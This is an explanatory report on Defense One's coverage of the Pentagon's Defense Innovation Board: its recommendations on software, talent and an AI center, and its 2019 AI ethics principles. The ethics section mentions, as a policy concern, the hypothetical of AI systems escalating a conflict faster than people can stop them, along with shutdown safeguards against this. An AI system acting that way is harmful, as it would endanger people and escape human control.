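# Defense One's coverage of the Defense Innovation Board under Eric Schmidt

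## What was the Defense Innovation Board, and how did Defense One follow it?

The Defense Innovation Board was a panel of outsiders, mostly from technology companies and universities, that advised the US secretary of defense on adopting new technology and new ways of working. Defense Secretary Ash Carter announced the panel on March 2, 2016, under the name Defense Innovation Advisory Board. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it until September 2020. The board continued until early 2026, when the Pentagon merged it with the much older Defense Science Board.

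Defense One is an online trade publication in Washington that covers military policy and technology. Its reporters obtained some of the board's advice before the members voted on it, and they were the first to report that the Pentagon wanted ethical principles for military AI. Outside writers argued in its opinion pages over what such boards are good for.

### Carter's board and its members

Carter created the board because he thought the world and the country's competitors were changing too fast for the department to "just keep doing what we are doing", as he said on the day of the announcement (FedScoop, *Google's Schmidt to head new Pentagon advisory board*). He also wanted to hear from people outside the department. Defense News (2016) described the board as a direct way for them, especially those from Silicon Valley, to reach him.

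In *Statement by Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook*, Cook (2016) said the new board would advise on innovation, as the Defense Business Board already did on business methods. It would cover subjects that Silicon Valley companies knew well: rapid prototyping, developing a product in repeated small steps, data analysis in business decisions, mobile and cloud applications, and sharing information within an organization. It would not discuss military operations or strategy. Carter and Schmidt, the board's chairman, would together choose up to 12 members.

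The limit on the board's subjects proved flexible. Within three years, defense officials had asked it for ethical principles on using AI in warfare, as Defense One reported in *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019). The request went far beyond mobile applications, though it did not involve advising on a military campaign.

Carter named the members in stages. In June 2016 he announced Reid Hoffman, the head of LinkedIn; William McRaven, a retired admiral who had led US Special Operations Command; and Walter Isaacson, a historian of innovation. In July he added more, including Amazon's chief executive Jeff Bezos, the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and Jennifer Pahlka, the founder of Code for America, according to DoD News' *Secretary Carter Names Additional Members of Defense Innovation Advisory Board* (2016). Cass Sunstein, a former Obama administration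 official, joined in the same round. Carter told them to keep the department "imbued with a culture of innovation", according to Defense News' *Neil deGrasse Tyson, Jeff Bezos join Defense Innovation Board* (2016). By January 2017 the board had 15 members, three more than Cook had announced.

Schmidt held a post at Google's parent company, Alphabet, for at least the first three years of his chairmanship, but the post changed. He was executive chairman when Carter appointed him and still held that title in January 2017, when Ferdinando (2017) covered the board's second meeting in *Advisory Board Approves 11 DoD Innovation Recommendations*. He kept it into November of that year. In April 2018 he told a committee of Congress that he was testifying as a private citizen and not "as a board member of Alphabet, Inc." (Schmidt (2018), in *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*), so he was still a director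 then. Photo captions describe him as a technical advisor to Alphabet in October 2018, in FedScoop, and in March 2019, in Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019). The board's own record doesn't show whether he held a post there in 2020. At the public meeting that March, he introduced eleven colleagues by name and occupation but said only "You know who I am" about himself.

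Defense One was imprecise about Schmidt's titles. Its *Here's How to Stop Squelching New Ideas* (2018) called him the "former Alphabet chief executive", but he had been chief executive of Google, from 2001 to 2011, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Pacific Century*. The January 2019 article on AI ethics correctly called him a former chairman of Google and Alphabet but omitted his advisory role, even though it discussed at some length Google's quarrel over Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage.

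### From a site visit to a vote

The board was legally a federal advisory committee, a group of outsiders that advises a US agency. A 1972 act allows agencies to consult such groups if, with some exceptions, they meet in public and keep open records. The board's renewable two-year mandate began in April 2016. Its members were unpaid special government employees, part-time advisers who keep their outside jobs but must obey federal conflict-of-interest law. They had no power over anyone in the Pentagon. Steve Blank, Joe Felter and Raj Shah wrote in Defense One's *Pentagon Advisory Boards Need to Offer 10X Ideas, Not 10% Ones* (2021) that members of such boards "can't hire, fire, or order people to do things". *Software Is Never Done* (McQuade, Murray and colleagues, 2019), the board's software study, opens with a notice that its conclusions are not necessarily the Pentagon's.

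Board members visited military sites before drafting their recommendations. Between October 2016 and January 2017 alone, groups of members went to the Army Research Lab, Bagram air base in Afghanistan, an aircraft carrier, the Air Force's laboratory in Ohio and a missile range in the Pacific. Members discussed the first set of recommendations at a public meeting on October 5, 2016. Federal Times' *Defense Innovation Board lays out first concepts* (2016) shows that some of them took questions from reporters afterwards.

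The board voted on that first set on January 9, 2017, and the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) give a fair idea of what an outsider in the room could learn. Ten members met in a Pentagon conference room in front of 86 people who were neither members nor staff. Joshua Marcuse, the executive director, read out a summary of each recommendation, members discussed it, and Schmidt called the votes in batches. The first recommendation proposed a chief innovation officer for the department. Pahlka was doubtful because, from what she had seen in state and local governments, she thought everything would depend on whether the officer had a budget and the authority to change policy. The recommendation passed by nine votes to one, and the minutes do not name the dissenter. The other ten passed unanimously, though Schmidt asked that the psychologist Adam Grant make the wording of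 one more precise.

The members had real disagreements, but the session moved quickly. It lasted ninety minutes, or about eight minutes for each of the eleven recommendations, and Schmidt also presented a twelfth, on collecting data, before it ended. The members must have done most of their arguing elsewhere.

Three years later the board met in a more open setting, though the written record shows less debate. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2020) describe its fourteenth public session, held on March 5, 2020, at a start-up hub in Austin, Texas. Five members attended in person and seven by telephone. Staff streamed the meeting live, and a full transcript accompanies the minutes. The members unanimously passed three recommendations. Members of the public could then speak for up to two minutes each, but the rules barred the board from replying. The minutes include fifteen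 comments, on subjects from supply chains to whether the Pentagon planned to use video games "to increase the lethality of the warfighter". The comment period lasted nine minutes, so most of these must have been submitted in writing.

Those minutes put attendance at 252, including 134 who watched online. That figure is probably too high, because the count of 118 people in the room comes from replies to the invitation, and one name appears four times in the list. The numbering of the sessions is also unreliable. The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2017) for July 12, 2017, and *Open Meeting Minutes* (2018) for the following January both describe a fourth public session, but Nextgov's *Neil deGrasse Tyson, Google Leaders Pitch Pentagon on Internal Accelerator* (2017) reports that a fifth took place in between.

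The public could watch the board's members vote but could not hear what officials told them in private. The Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016), the official notice of the first meeting, described it as "partially closed to the public". Air University's *Defense Innovation Board approves recommendations at quarterly meeting* gives a short account of the closed part of the January 2018 meeting, where defense officials briefed the members on building a more innovative workforce, working faster and using advances in technology. Those topics are broad enough to cover nearly everything the board ever advised on.

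After a vote, the recommendations went to the secretary, who could adopt, change or ignore them. At the first public meeting, Schmidt asked "how do we make sure they actually happen", Federal News Network reported. By 2020 the public agenda included a progress report on earlier advice, which took about ten minutes at the Austin meeting. Schmidt told the audience there that the members had not planned to write reports at first, "because we figured nobody would read them", but that the government had since begun to demand them. The Pentagon made its decisions on the advice in private. Defense One's January 2019 article reported that Pentagon leaders would decide "behind closed doors" how to apply the ethical principles, and Marcuse said that they needed to do this away from the public eye.

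The board also depended on who was secretary of defense. In January 2017, shortly before James Mattis replaced Carter, Schmidt said he expected everyone to stay if Mattis wanted them. "No one has told me they are leaving," he told reporters, according to Small Wars Journal. That November, Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017) still called the future of the board and its recommendations "undetermined". This was more pessimistic than the facts warranted, since the board had held a public meeting the week before, although its first mandate had only five months left.

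Schmidt's term ended in September 2020. ExecutiveGov's *Mark Sirangelo Succeeds Eric Schmidt as Defense Innovation Board Chair* (2020) reported that Hoffman and Isaacson left at the same time and that Mark Sirangelo, a former space executive at Sierra Nevada Corporation, became chair. Pahlka's four-year term also ended.

### Defense One as reporter and host

Atlantic Media, which then published *The Atlantic*, started Defense One in 2013 as a free site with news and a section called "ideas", according to Adweek's *Atlantic Media Launches 'Defense One'*. The site now belongs to GovExec, which "helps contractors and government leaders support each other", according to Defense One's own profile. Its readers are largely the people the board was advising. In promotional material, GovExec claimed in 2021 that 77 percent of the audience was in the executive branch, Congress or the military (GovExec's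 *Award-Winning Journalists Tara Copp, Jacqueline Feldscher, Jen Hlad, and Caitlin Kenney* (2021)), and in 2023 that the site had well over a million page views a month (GovExec's *Ten Years of Defense One* (2023)).

Defense One had only eight full-time editorial staff, according to an early Digiday profile, and they also republished articles from sister titles such as Nextgov and Government Executive. Government Executive republished Defense One's work too. *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019) is a Defense One article that also ran in Government Executive, so the two versions are not independent reports.

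Patrick Tucker, who covers technology, wrote the November 2017 article on Schmidt and China and the 2026 report on the merger. He was still covering the subject last summer, in *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026). The list of 86 outsiders at the January 2017 meeting also includes a "Mr. Patrick Tucker", but it does not give employers.

Tucker's articles are news, while the "Ideas" pages carry opinion by outsiders, often people with experience of the subject. Blank had briefly served on a Pentagon board, and Eliahu Niewood, who replied to Blank and his co-authors in Defense One's *What Can the Pentagon Realistically Get from Its Advisory Boards?* (2021), had chaired the Air Force's advisory board. Their praise or criticism of advisory boards is their own, not a finding by Defense One's reporters. News and opinion sometimes overlap, though. Defense One's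 *The Pentagon's AI Ethics Draft Is Actually Pretty Good* (2019) reports a vote and an interview, but its headline gives an opinion. Blank, who wrote an opinion piece in 2021, had also been the main outside commentator in the January 2018 news article.

Carter announced Hoffman, McRaven and Isaacson as board members at Defense One's own Tech Summit in Washington on June 10, 2016, where the publication's executive editor, Kevin Baron, introduced him, according to *Carter Stresses Importance of Innovation to Warfighters* (Garamone, 2016), an article from the Pentagon's news service. Baron later said that such events "serve one purpose: journalism". They also depend on senior officials agreeing to come, which gives a publication a reason to stay on good terms with them. One announcement isn't enough to tell whether this affected the coverage.

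The account of Defense One's coverage given here rests on seven articles:

- November 1, 2017: *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*, news, by Tucker, on a conference talk.
- January 2018: *Here's How to Stop Squelching New Ideas*, news, on draft recommendations that Defense One obtained before the vote.
- January 2019: *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War*, news. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Seeks 'Ethical Principles' for AI Use* credits Defense One with reporting the request first.
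- October 2019: *The Pentagon's AI Ethics Draft Is Actually Pretty Good*, news with a verdict.
- January 2021: *Pentagon Advisory Boards Need to Offer 10X Ideas, Not 10% Ones*, opinion, by Blank, Felter and Shah.
- February 2021: *What Can the Pentagon Realistically Get from Its Advisory Boards?*, opinion, by Niewood.
- February 3, 2026: *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding*, news, by Tucker, on the merger.

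Searches found no Defense One articles on the board's founding, its first meetings or the software study, and the list has none on Schmidt's departure. Defense One may well have covered all four topics.

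## What did the board advise on software, AI and talent, and what came of it?

The board's early advice dealt mostly with people and software, and the results were uneven. The Pentagon set up an AI center much like the one the board had proposed, and Congress wrote parts of the board's software study into law. The plan for a chief innovation officer stalled within a year. In 2019 the board was still asking for a proper career track for the military's programmers.

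### The first twelve recommendations

The members approved eleven recommendations in January 2017 and a twelfth that July. In the Defense Innovation Board's *Recommendations* they fall into three groups:

- People and culture: appoint a chief innovation officer, make computer science a core skill of the forces, and encourage experiments and dissent, with bonuses and awards for managers who allow them.
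- Technology: check weapons regularly for cybersecurity weaknesses, set up a center for AI and machine learning, make more use of existing waivers from purchasing rules, and put more money into small, fast units such as DIUx, the Pentagon office that buys from start-ups.
- Practices: obtain the source code of all software written for the Pentagon, put a team of programmers at each major command, make computing power and bandwidth plentiful, reward people who cut paperwork, and collect and share far more data.

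Carter accepted the innovation officer, the computer science proposal and the AI center in October 2016, more than two months before the vote, Ferdinando reported. Mattis then reviewed the whole list again.

The recommendation on data changed the most before it passed. The Defense Innovation Board's *Fact Sheet on Recommendations for the Public Meeting on January 9, 2017* (2017) described one new system that would hold "all or most DoD data". At the April meeting, Eric Lander, who ran a biomedical research institute, asked how the Pentagon would keep an enemy from finding everything in one place, and Tyson brought up the burning of the Library of Alexandria. Milo Medin of Google replied that shared storage is easier to protect because its managers can control and log access and split encrypted data between several sites. McRaven raised a different doubt, saying that software meant to predict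 roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan had never worked, while talking to village elders had. The version that passed in July no longer required a single store.

Keeping programmers close to commanders produced an early success. On a visit to an air operations center in Qatar in October 2016, board members saw staff using a whiteboard to plan the refueling of 250 to 300 aircraft by 40 to 50 tankers. The board's part was limited to noticing the problem. DIUx took it up, and six Air Force programmers, three of whom wrote software only in their spare time, built a replacement between December and March. Lieutenant Colonel Enrique Oti, who led them, told the board in July 2017 that the project had cost about $1.5 million and had probably paid for itself in seven days, according to the Defense Innovation Board's minutes. At his figure of $200,000 per tanker flight, that means saving about one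 flight a day, which is believable for an operation of that size.

### A chief innovation officer

The board had found many offices working on innovation with little contact between them, an "innovation archipelago", and wanted one officer to connect them. The officer would run competitions for ideas and an internal network for sharing methods. The board weighed two versions of the job. An officer who reported to the secretary or deputy secretary would have authority and a budget but would need Senate confirmation, which could delay or stop the reform. An adviser on a fixed term could start at once but might have too little influence. The board leaned towards the first version, which partly addressed Pahlka's worry about budget and authority.

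Carter said in October 2016 that the chief innovation officer would "serve as a spearhead for innovation activities" (Thomas 2016, *Secretary Carter Working to Build Bridges Between DOD and Civilian Scientists*). Mattis put the post under review. Congress had meanwhile ordered the Pentagon to split its purchasing and technology office in two, and the head of one half would serve as chief technology officer. FedScoop's *What will happen to the plans for a chief innovation officer* describes the resulting confusion in April 2017. McQuade told reporters that the board wanted someone to work on innovation across the whole department, not just in research. Schmidt said the board did not want to "get in the middle of how the Pentagon runs itself", although the proposal would have added a senior official.

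By July Mattis had left the decision to his deputy, as part of a wider reorganization. Marcuse told the board that others were already doing much of the work, citing a three-day design course for sailors and Marines. In January 2018 Blank was still telling Defense One that the Pentagon needed an innovation office, or at least an officer, with real money and authority, so the post probably did not exist by then.

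### Careers for programmers and technical staff

Military doctors and lawyers have their own career paths, and the board wanted one for computer scientists. Some service members trained in computing for about two years, worked in it for two or three, and then moved to an unrelated job. The board proposed a separate track that would protect them from such moves, with scholarships or debt relief for students who agreed to serve. Grant thought keeping people in one specialty also had a risk, because after two or three years they stop questioning their assumptions. He suggested moving them around within computing, and McRaven suggested a tour in industry.

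Carter focused on recruiting, the easier half of the proposal, through civilian scholarships and officer training programs at universities. The other half required changing how the military promotes people. Pahlka told the July 2017 meeting that a 1980 law gave officers only one path to higher rank. She described a colonel who was making progress on buying software but would end his career by staying in the job.

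The board tried again in January 2018 with a broader proposal. According to a draft obtained by Defense One, a new career field would cover innovation, data science, fast development and purchasing, and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics), with members working in small teams across the services. The board approved the career field and a training program in technology and innovation for senior leaders. Air University reported that it put off votes on two other ideas in Defense One's preview, a fast track for new technology and an incubator for ideas from the ranks. Defense One had clearly said that the proposals were drafts awaiting a vote, but the words "Tells DoD" in its headline made them sound settled.

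The Pentagon had already started the training. Defense One reported that several generals and admirals had taken a weeklong entrepreneurship class the week before, so the board can't take credit for it.

There is less sign of the career field. In April 2018 Schmidt told Congress that the Pentagon had "shockingly few" software people. He praised Kessel Run, an Air Force project that had trained more than 70 airmen to write software for air operations centers, but most of them were on temporary assignments because the project had no permanent posts. A year later, McQuade and colleagues still recommended a "high-visibility, high-priority career track" for software developers in the software study, so neither of the earlier proposals can have achieved much. Congress then ordered a new policy on managing digital and software staff in the defense law for 2020, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's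 *Meeting the Software Challenge*, but a policy falls well short of a career track.

### A center for AI

The board wanted the Pentagon to build a central, well-funded AI organization with deep expertise of its own, as it had once done for nuclear weapons. The center would carry out applied research, coordinate work across the department and keep in touch with companies and universities. Carter announced a more modest version, with prize competitions and a "virtual center of excellence" in machine learning.

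In July 2017 Marcuse reported that the deputy secretary had asked the board for a more detailed plan. Nine months later Schmidt still described the center to Congress as a proposal. On June 27, 2018, about twenty months after the board first suggested one, Deputy Secretary Patrick Shanahan signed the memo that created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. According to Breaking Defense's *Joint Artificial Intelligence Center Created Under DoD CIO* (2018), the center reported to the Pentagon's chief information officer and would oversee almost all AI work in the department, though the services and agencies kept control of projects under $15 million. It would also supply common standards, tools and data.

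GovAI's *JAIC*, a short analysis by a research group that studies AI governance, presents the center as the board's idea put into practice, and the request for a detailed plan supports this. However, the board had first proposed a research organization, while Shanahan's center was mainly supposed to get AI tools into use quickly. Schmidt's testimony in April 2018 was already closer to Shanahan's version, with a central office for coordination and shared expertise while the services ran their own projects. *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board* (Ferdinando, 2018) reports that a DIUx official briefed the board on the new center about two weeks after the memo.

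The Pentagon still has a central AI office, now called the Chief Digital and AI Office. Stanley (2026) presented the office's work to a House subcommittee in May in *Written Statement for the Record*. The Pentagon had announced in January that it would align the office more closely with its research and engineering chief.

### Schmidt's warning about China

On November 1, 2017, while the AI center was still a plan, Schmidt spoke at a conference of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Defense One headlined its report *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt*.

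The CNAS transcript doesn't support the headline. In *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security*, Schmidt (2017) said he had read China's new AI strategy, and he summarized it as China catching up by 2020, being better than the US by 2025 and dominating the AI industries by 2030. He attributed these claims to the Chinese government. He gave his own forecast later, when someone asked whether the US would still be dominant in five years. He assumed that the American lead would continue over that time and that China would catch up very quickly, so the two might be at about the same level by about 2022. He found it "hard to see how China would have passed us" by then, and he gave no date of his own for China moving ahead.

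Defense One quoted the three dates right after describing China's plan, so a careful reader could have guessed where they came from, but it left out the remark about the Chinese government. In its version of Schmidt's own forecast, the US lead would last five years "and then" China would catch up, while the transcript has only "and". CNAS edited the transcript for clarity, so Schmidt may have said "then". He also did little to prevent the confusion, as he didn't correct another questioner who claimed he had said China would be ahead by 2020.

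The rest of the article is closer to the talk. Schmidt called for a national effort like the one that followed the Soviet launch of Sputnik, and he criticized the Trump administration over research funding and its travel ban. Defense One added that the 2018 budget request would cut basic science and research by $4.3 billion, about 13 percent compared with 2016, while adding $117 million for such work in the Pentagon. Schmidt said it felt as if the US was fighting "with one hand behind our back". On the travel ban, he said that Iran produced some of the best computer scientists and that he wanted them in the US, working for Alphabet and Google. His advice matched his company's interest in hiring, which he did not hide. Defense One left out his more hopeful point that computer science had become the most popular subject at leading American universities.

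The article called the future of the board and its recommendations "undetermined", which would have been fair in April 2017. Marcuse said then that the work was in "a bit of a pause" while Mattis reviewed the list, although Schmidt told reporters it was "full speed ahead", as FedScoop reported. The Defense Innovation Board's minutes for the April meeting confirm that Mattis was evaluating every recommendation. By July several were moving. Mattis had asked for more specific advice on cybersecurity, the deputy secretary wanted the plan for an AI center, and board members were contributing to the new National Defense Strategy. The board had also passed the twelfth recommendation, which Defense One did not mention. By November, "undetermined" was a fair description of the innovation officer recommendation but not of the list as a whole.

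### Cloud computing

In February 2026 Defense One named "large-scale enterprise cloud computing" as one of the board's recommendations that the Pentagon had later adopted. The board's original advice was more broadly to bring the Pentagon's information technology up to industry standards. Its examples included cloud computing (renting shared computing power and storage over a network), better wireless, mobile devices and a platform for downloading apps. The members were thinking of everyday problems as well as AI. In January 2017 Schmidt complained that staff spent a great deal of time deleting emails because their inboxes were so small.

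By April 2018 the Pentagon had decided to adopt cloud computing across the department, and Schmidt welcomed the decision in testimony to Congress. So Defense One was right that the Pentagon chose the course the board had recommended. The board's influence on the decision is less clear, since Schmidt also said that parts of the department had begun moving to the cloud in recent years. The decision was also hard to carry out. In 2021 the Pentagon cancelled JEDI, its planned cloud contract worth up to $10 billion.

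### The software study

Congress ordered the software study in the defense law for 2018, which required the board to review the Pentagon's software rules and programs and recommend changes, including to legislation. Bess Dopkeen, the study's first director, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that lawmakers were frustrated above all by the F-35 fighter. She said the Pentagon had built the jet assuming it could plug in the computer later, and delays and cost overruns followed.

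The study's central claim is that the Pentagon buys software as if it were hardware. For an aircraft carrier, it makes sense to spend years on the requirements, choose a contractor, check that the finished ship meets the requirements and then maintain it for decades. The Pentagon used the same sequence for software, but by the time a program reached its users, their needs and the enemy's tactics had often changed. Old software also collects known security holes, while old hardware can go on doing its job. In July 2017, Medin had told the board about a Navy ship where a depth gauge with glowing tubes from the 1950s or 1960s still worked perfectly well. The computer beside it had recently been upgraded from Windows 98 to Windows XP, which was itself long out of date.

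This is why McQuade and colleagues treated speed as the main measure of a software program. Short cycles force developers to start with the functions that matter most. Users find faults early, when fixing them is cheaper, and their comments improve the next version. Programmers can close security holes sooner, and forces can react faster to an enemy's actions. The study's targets were a first working version within six months and improvements every three months. Oti had told the board that the Pentagon on average took 105 months, almost nine years, to deploy software.

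The board also wanted speed to replace worse measures of software, such as lines of code. The F-35 program had boasted of about 10 million lines, but McQuade told reporters that managers should never use lines of code to run a program, because a contractor paid by the line has a reason to write too many (*DIB Calls for Revamped View of Software Development, Acquisition*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2019).

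A weakness of the argument is that fast delivery makes software safer only if testing keeps up. At the July 2017 meeting, Mary Witkowski of Google had already warned that the new refueling software might introduce new vulnerabilities. To address this problem, the study proposed automating the tests, including security checks, so that they could run with every update.

McQuade and colleagues made ten main recommendations and sixteen further ones. The two with the largest consequences were to create a separate purchasing route for software, built around continuous delivery, and a single budget category to pay for it. They also asked for shared computing infrastructure in each service, software units of military and civilian staff, and access to source code, which the board had first requested in 2016. They recommended that one part of the military be able to accept another's security approval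 instead of repeating the work, and that programs start from a list of desired features instead of rigid requirements.

Much of this advice was old, as the study openly acknowledged. It said that a 1987 Defense Science Board report "pretty much said it all", and its first frequently asked question was whether others had recommended all of this before, to which it answered yes.

This time Congress acted quickly. The study came out on May 3, 2019 (a later account in Air & Space Forces Magazine dates it to March). By then Dopkeen had joined the staff of the House Armed Services Committee, and she helped write the study's recommendations into the defense law for 2020. Besides the policy on digital staff, the law called for a software strategy and new training, and it gave the Pentagon authority to deliver and update software continuously. Few advisory reports reach legislation so directly, though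 most of this account comes from Dopkeen.

The budget change took a year longer. Congress gives the Pentagon separate funds for research, for buying equipment and for running it, which officials call "colors" of money. A software update may fix a fault, add a feature and test something else at once, so it could need all three. A manager with the wrong color of money might have to stop work until the next year's budget. The Pentagon had asked for pilot projects with a single budget line, and Congress then created a budget activity that can pay for software at any stage. This activity is part of the research budget, so it falls short of the new category the board had asked for, but it solves much the same problem for the programs that can use it.

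In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the new purchasing route, the Software Acquisition Pathway, mandatory. In its study, the board had hoped that all Pentagon software projects would be ready to change to modern methods by 2022, and "by choice". In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the office that oversees the services' weapons and software testing by about half, Defense One reported in 2026. A former official told the publication that the cut need not matter, because the services do the first tests themselves and have the strongest reasons to do them well.

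## How did Defense One report the board's AI ethics principles?

The board was drafting ethical principles for military AI while it finished its software study. Defense One broke that story in January 2019, then reported the board's vote on the principles in October, the Pentagon's plan to adopt them in February 2020, and their absence from a new AI strategy in 2026. Its reporting was mostly accurate, but twice it made the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons sound stricter than it is.

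### The request

Defense officials wanted principles for two reasons. First, the Pentagon had a policy on autonomy in weapons but none on using AI "across the broad range of military missions", as Paul Scharre, a specialist in autonomous weapons at CNAS, told Defense One. Second, Silicon Valley distrusted the military after Project Maven.

Google was the Pentagon's partner in Maven. Officials said the software would only lighten the workload of analysts who studied drone footage, but admitted that the larger aim was to make the military better at its work, which sometimes means killing people. In May 2018, more than 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against the project, according to the Arms Control Association. Google then said it would not renew the contract and promised never to develop AI for weapons. Defense One wrote that employees "resigned en masse", but the Arms Control Association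 mentions only the petition.

Marcuse hoped that published principles would ease the worries of companies that might work with the Pentagon. He said the request came from inside the department, particularly from its chief information officer, Dana Deasy, and had Mattis's full support. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, says Mattis made the request and treats the Google revolt as the main cause. Klare adds that the Pentagon was responding to a public campaign for a treaty against fully autonomous weapons.

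The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, which its members approved on October 31, 2019, describes a 15-month study. The work must therefore have started in summer 2018, about half a year before Defense One revealed it.

Marcuse told Defense One not to expect a strict list of commandments. The board's staff were asking commanders what questions they had about AI and writing battle scenarios to test those questions, so the advice could vary by situation. The board did eventually publish a list of five general principles, and it used scenarios to check them. It held a classified session in which a "red team" looked for weaknesses, and an exercise built on realistic policy problems. It also held two public listening sessions, consulted more than 100 experts and received almost 200 pages of public comments. The work finished four months after the June date Defense One had reported.

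### The supposed human veto

The January article said that a 2012 doctrine requires a human to have "veto power over any action" an autonomous system might take in combat. That doctrine, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, contains no such rule. It requires engineers to design weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

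By the Pentagon's definition, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human input once someone has activated it. The directive allowed such weapons under different conditions:

- Weapons that an operator supervises and can override could defend bases and crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they did not select people as targets.
- Autonomous weapons could use non-lethal means such as electronic jamming against equipment.
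- For any other autonomous weapon, two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had to give their approval, once before development and again before fielding. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary could waive everything in this review except the legal part.

The directive provided something like a veto only for the supervised weapons. For the others, it required that operators have clear procedures for switching functions off, but not that anyone be in a position to block each attack.

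The mistake was common, and PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* also described the directive as requiring humans to be in control of automated weapons. Defense One was right that the directive left out decision support and predictive analysis, the uses of AI in which companies were moving fastest. Its October article was more careful, linking the phrase "appropriate levels of judgment" to the 2012 doctrine without mentioning a veto.

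### The five principles

The board's first principle, "responsible", is that people should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" over AI systems and answer for their "development, deployment, use, and outcomes". According to the supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the people who design, buy and test a system need clear lines of authority from the start, because organizations often look for the responsible person only after something has gone wrong. It says that commanders in combat need training and enough information about how the system behaves, and that the military must afterwards hold its own people to account for violations of the laws of war. The board also worried that two opposing AI systems could escalate a conflict faster than people could stop it. It suggested limiting the force a system may use, among other safeguards similar to the circuit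 breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange.

"Equitable" means taking "deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias" that would inadvertently harm people, in combat or elsewhere. The board expected this to matter most outside combat. For example, software trained on old promotion records could repeat old prejudices, so engineers would have to check both the data and their measures of success. The board avoided the word "fair" because the Pentagon wants an unfair advantage in any fight. The Intercept (2019) cited this choice, and the board's tolerance of some bias, as evidence that the Pentagon was dismissing moral problems. That criticism is too harsh, because the supporting document discusses fairness in decisions about staff at some length and also describes a court case over a faulty formula that Idaho used to allocate disability benefits.

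Under the board's "traceable" principle, the Pentagon's technical experts should have "an appropriate understanding" of how engineers develop its AI systems and how the systems work. Methods, data sources and design records should be open to audit. Heather Roff, a researcher who helped write the draft, told Defense One that an audit should also cover who has access to the data and whether anyone is reusing a model for another purpose. Reuse matters because one unit's software may be useful to another with a quite different mission. Defense One overstated the principle when it wrote that technicians must be able to see how the software reached any given conclusion. The board knew that this was often impossible with existing AI and recommended more research on the problem.

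A "reliable" system has "an explicit, well-defined domain of use". Testers must check that it is safe, secure and robust within that domain throughout its service. Defense One expected this to be the hardest principle to meet, and Roff said the Pentagon's old testing methods would not work for the new tools. Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense* gives the board's reasons, including that an AI system may keep learning after testing. Roff warned that testing would be a serious obstacle to fielding systems quickly. That was awkward for the board because only six months earlier it had made speed its main measure of a software program.

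The last principle, "governable", requires systems that can "detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption", and calls for "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" when a system starts to escalate a conflict or otherwise misbehave. Klare reports that the board added the words "human or automated" late because some members thought the earlier text left too much to chance. According to Brookings, the members had debated whether a system slow enough for a person to stop would still be useful. They settled on an off switch that might work without a person. Roff called the principle a "failsafe" and said engineers should plan for "graceful degradation", so that one layer's failure doesn't bring down the whole system. They would also have to consider what could go wrong when someone switches an AI system off.

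### From draft to policy

On February 18, 2020, Defense One's *Pentagon to Adopt Detailed Principles for Using AI* reported that the Pentagon would soon adopt rules that closely followed the board's draft. The article's writer, Tucker, relied on unnamed officials for the rules' contents, and a spokesman for the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center confirmed that adoption was near. Defense Secretary Mark Esper signed the memo adopting the rules on February 21, and the Pentagon announced it on February 24.

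Lopez (2020), in *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics*, gives the final wording. The main differences from the draft are these:

| Principle | Board's draft, October 2019 | Pentagon's version, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | "Human beings" use "appropriate levels of judgment" and answer for "outcomes" as well as use | "DoD personnel" use appropriate "judgment and care"; no mention of outcomes |
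| Equitable | "Avoid" unintended bias that would harm people | "Minimize" unintended bias; no mention of harm |
| Traceable | "Technical experts" understand the systems | "Relevant personnel" understand the systems |
| Reliable | Tests cover safety, security and "robustness" | Tests cover safety, security and "effectiveness" |
| Governable | "Human or automated" shutdown of systems that show "escalatory or other behavior" | Ability to shut down systems that show "unintended behavior" |

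The Pentagon made the text firmer by changing "should" to "will" throughout, but most of its other changes loosened it. Minimizing bias is easier than avoiding it, and a system can be effective in ordinary conditions without being robust when an enemy interferes with it. The Pentagon also undid the board's late amendment on automatic shutdown and dropped the reference to escalation, the danger that most concerned arms control groups. The change to "relevant personnel" could be an improvement if it means that operators, as well as engineers, must understand the systems.

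Defense One therefore correctly predicted the five headings and most of the text, but a reader would not have expected the changes on outcomes and escalation. The article did include a warning about escalation from Frank Sauer, a member of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. He called the board's report "very well thought-out" but feared what could happen once militaries automated every step from finding a target to killing it. Rebecca Crootof, a law professor, wanted the Pentagon to publish how it reviews weapons that use AI and how it would hold people accountable for accidents.

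### Was the draft "pretty good"?

In October 2019, Defense One compared the board's principles favorably with those of technology companies. It argued that the board's principles went further than the companies' lists, which read like marketing and seldom restricted the sharing of tools or required traceable results. It noted that Google's list was only 882 words long and that Google had dissolved its AI ethics board within a week.

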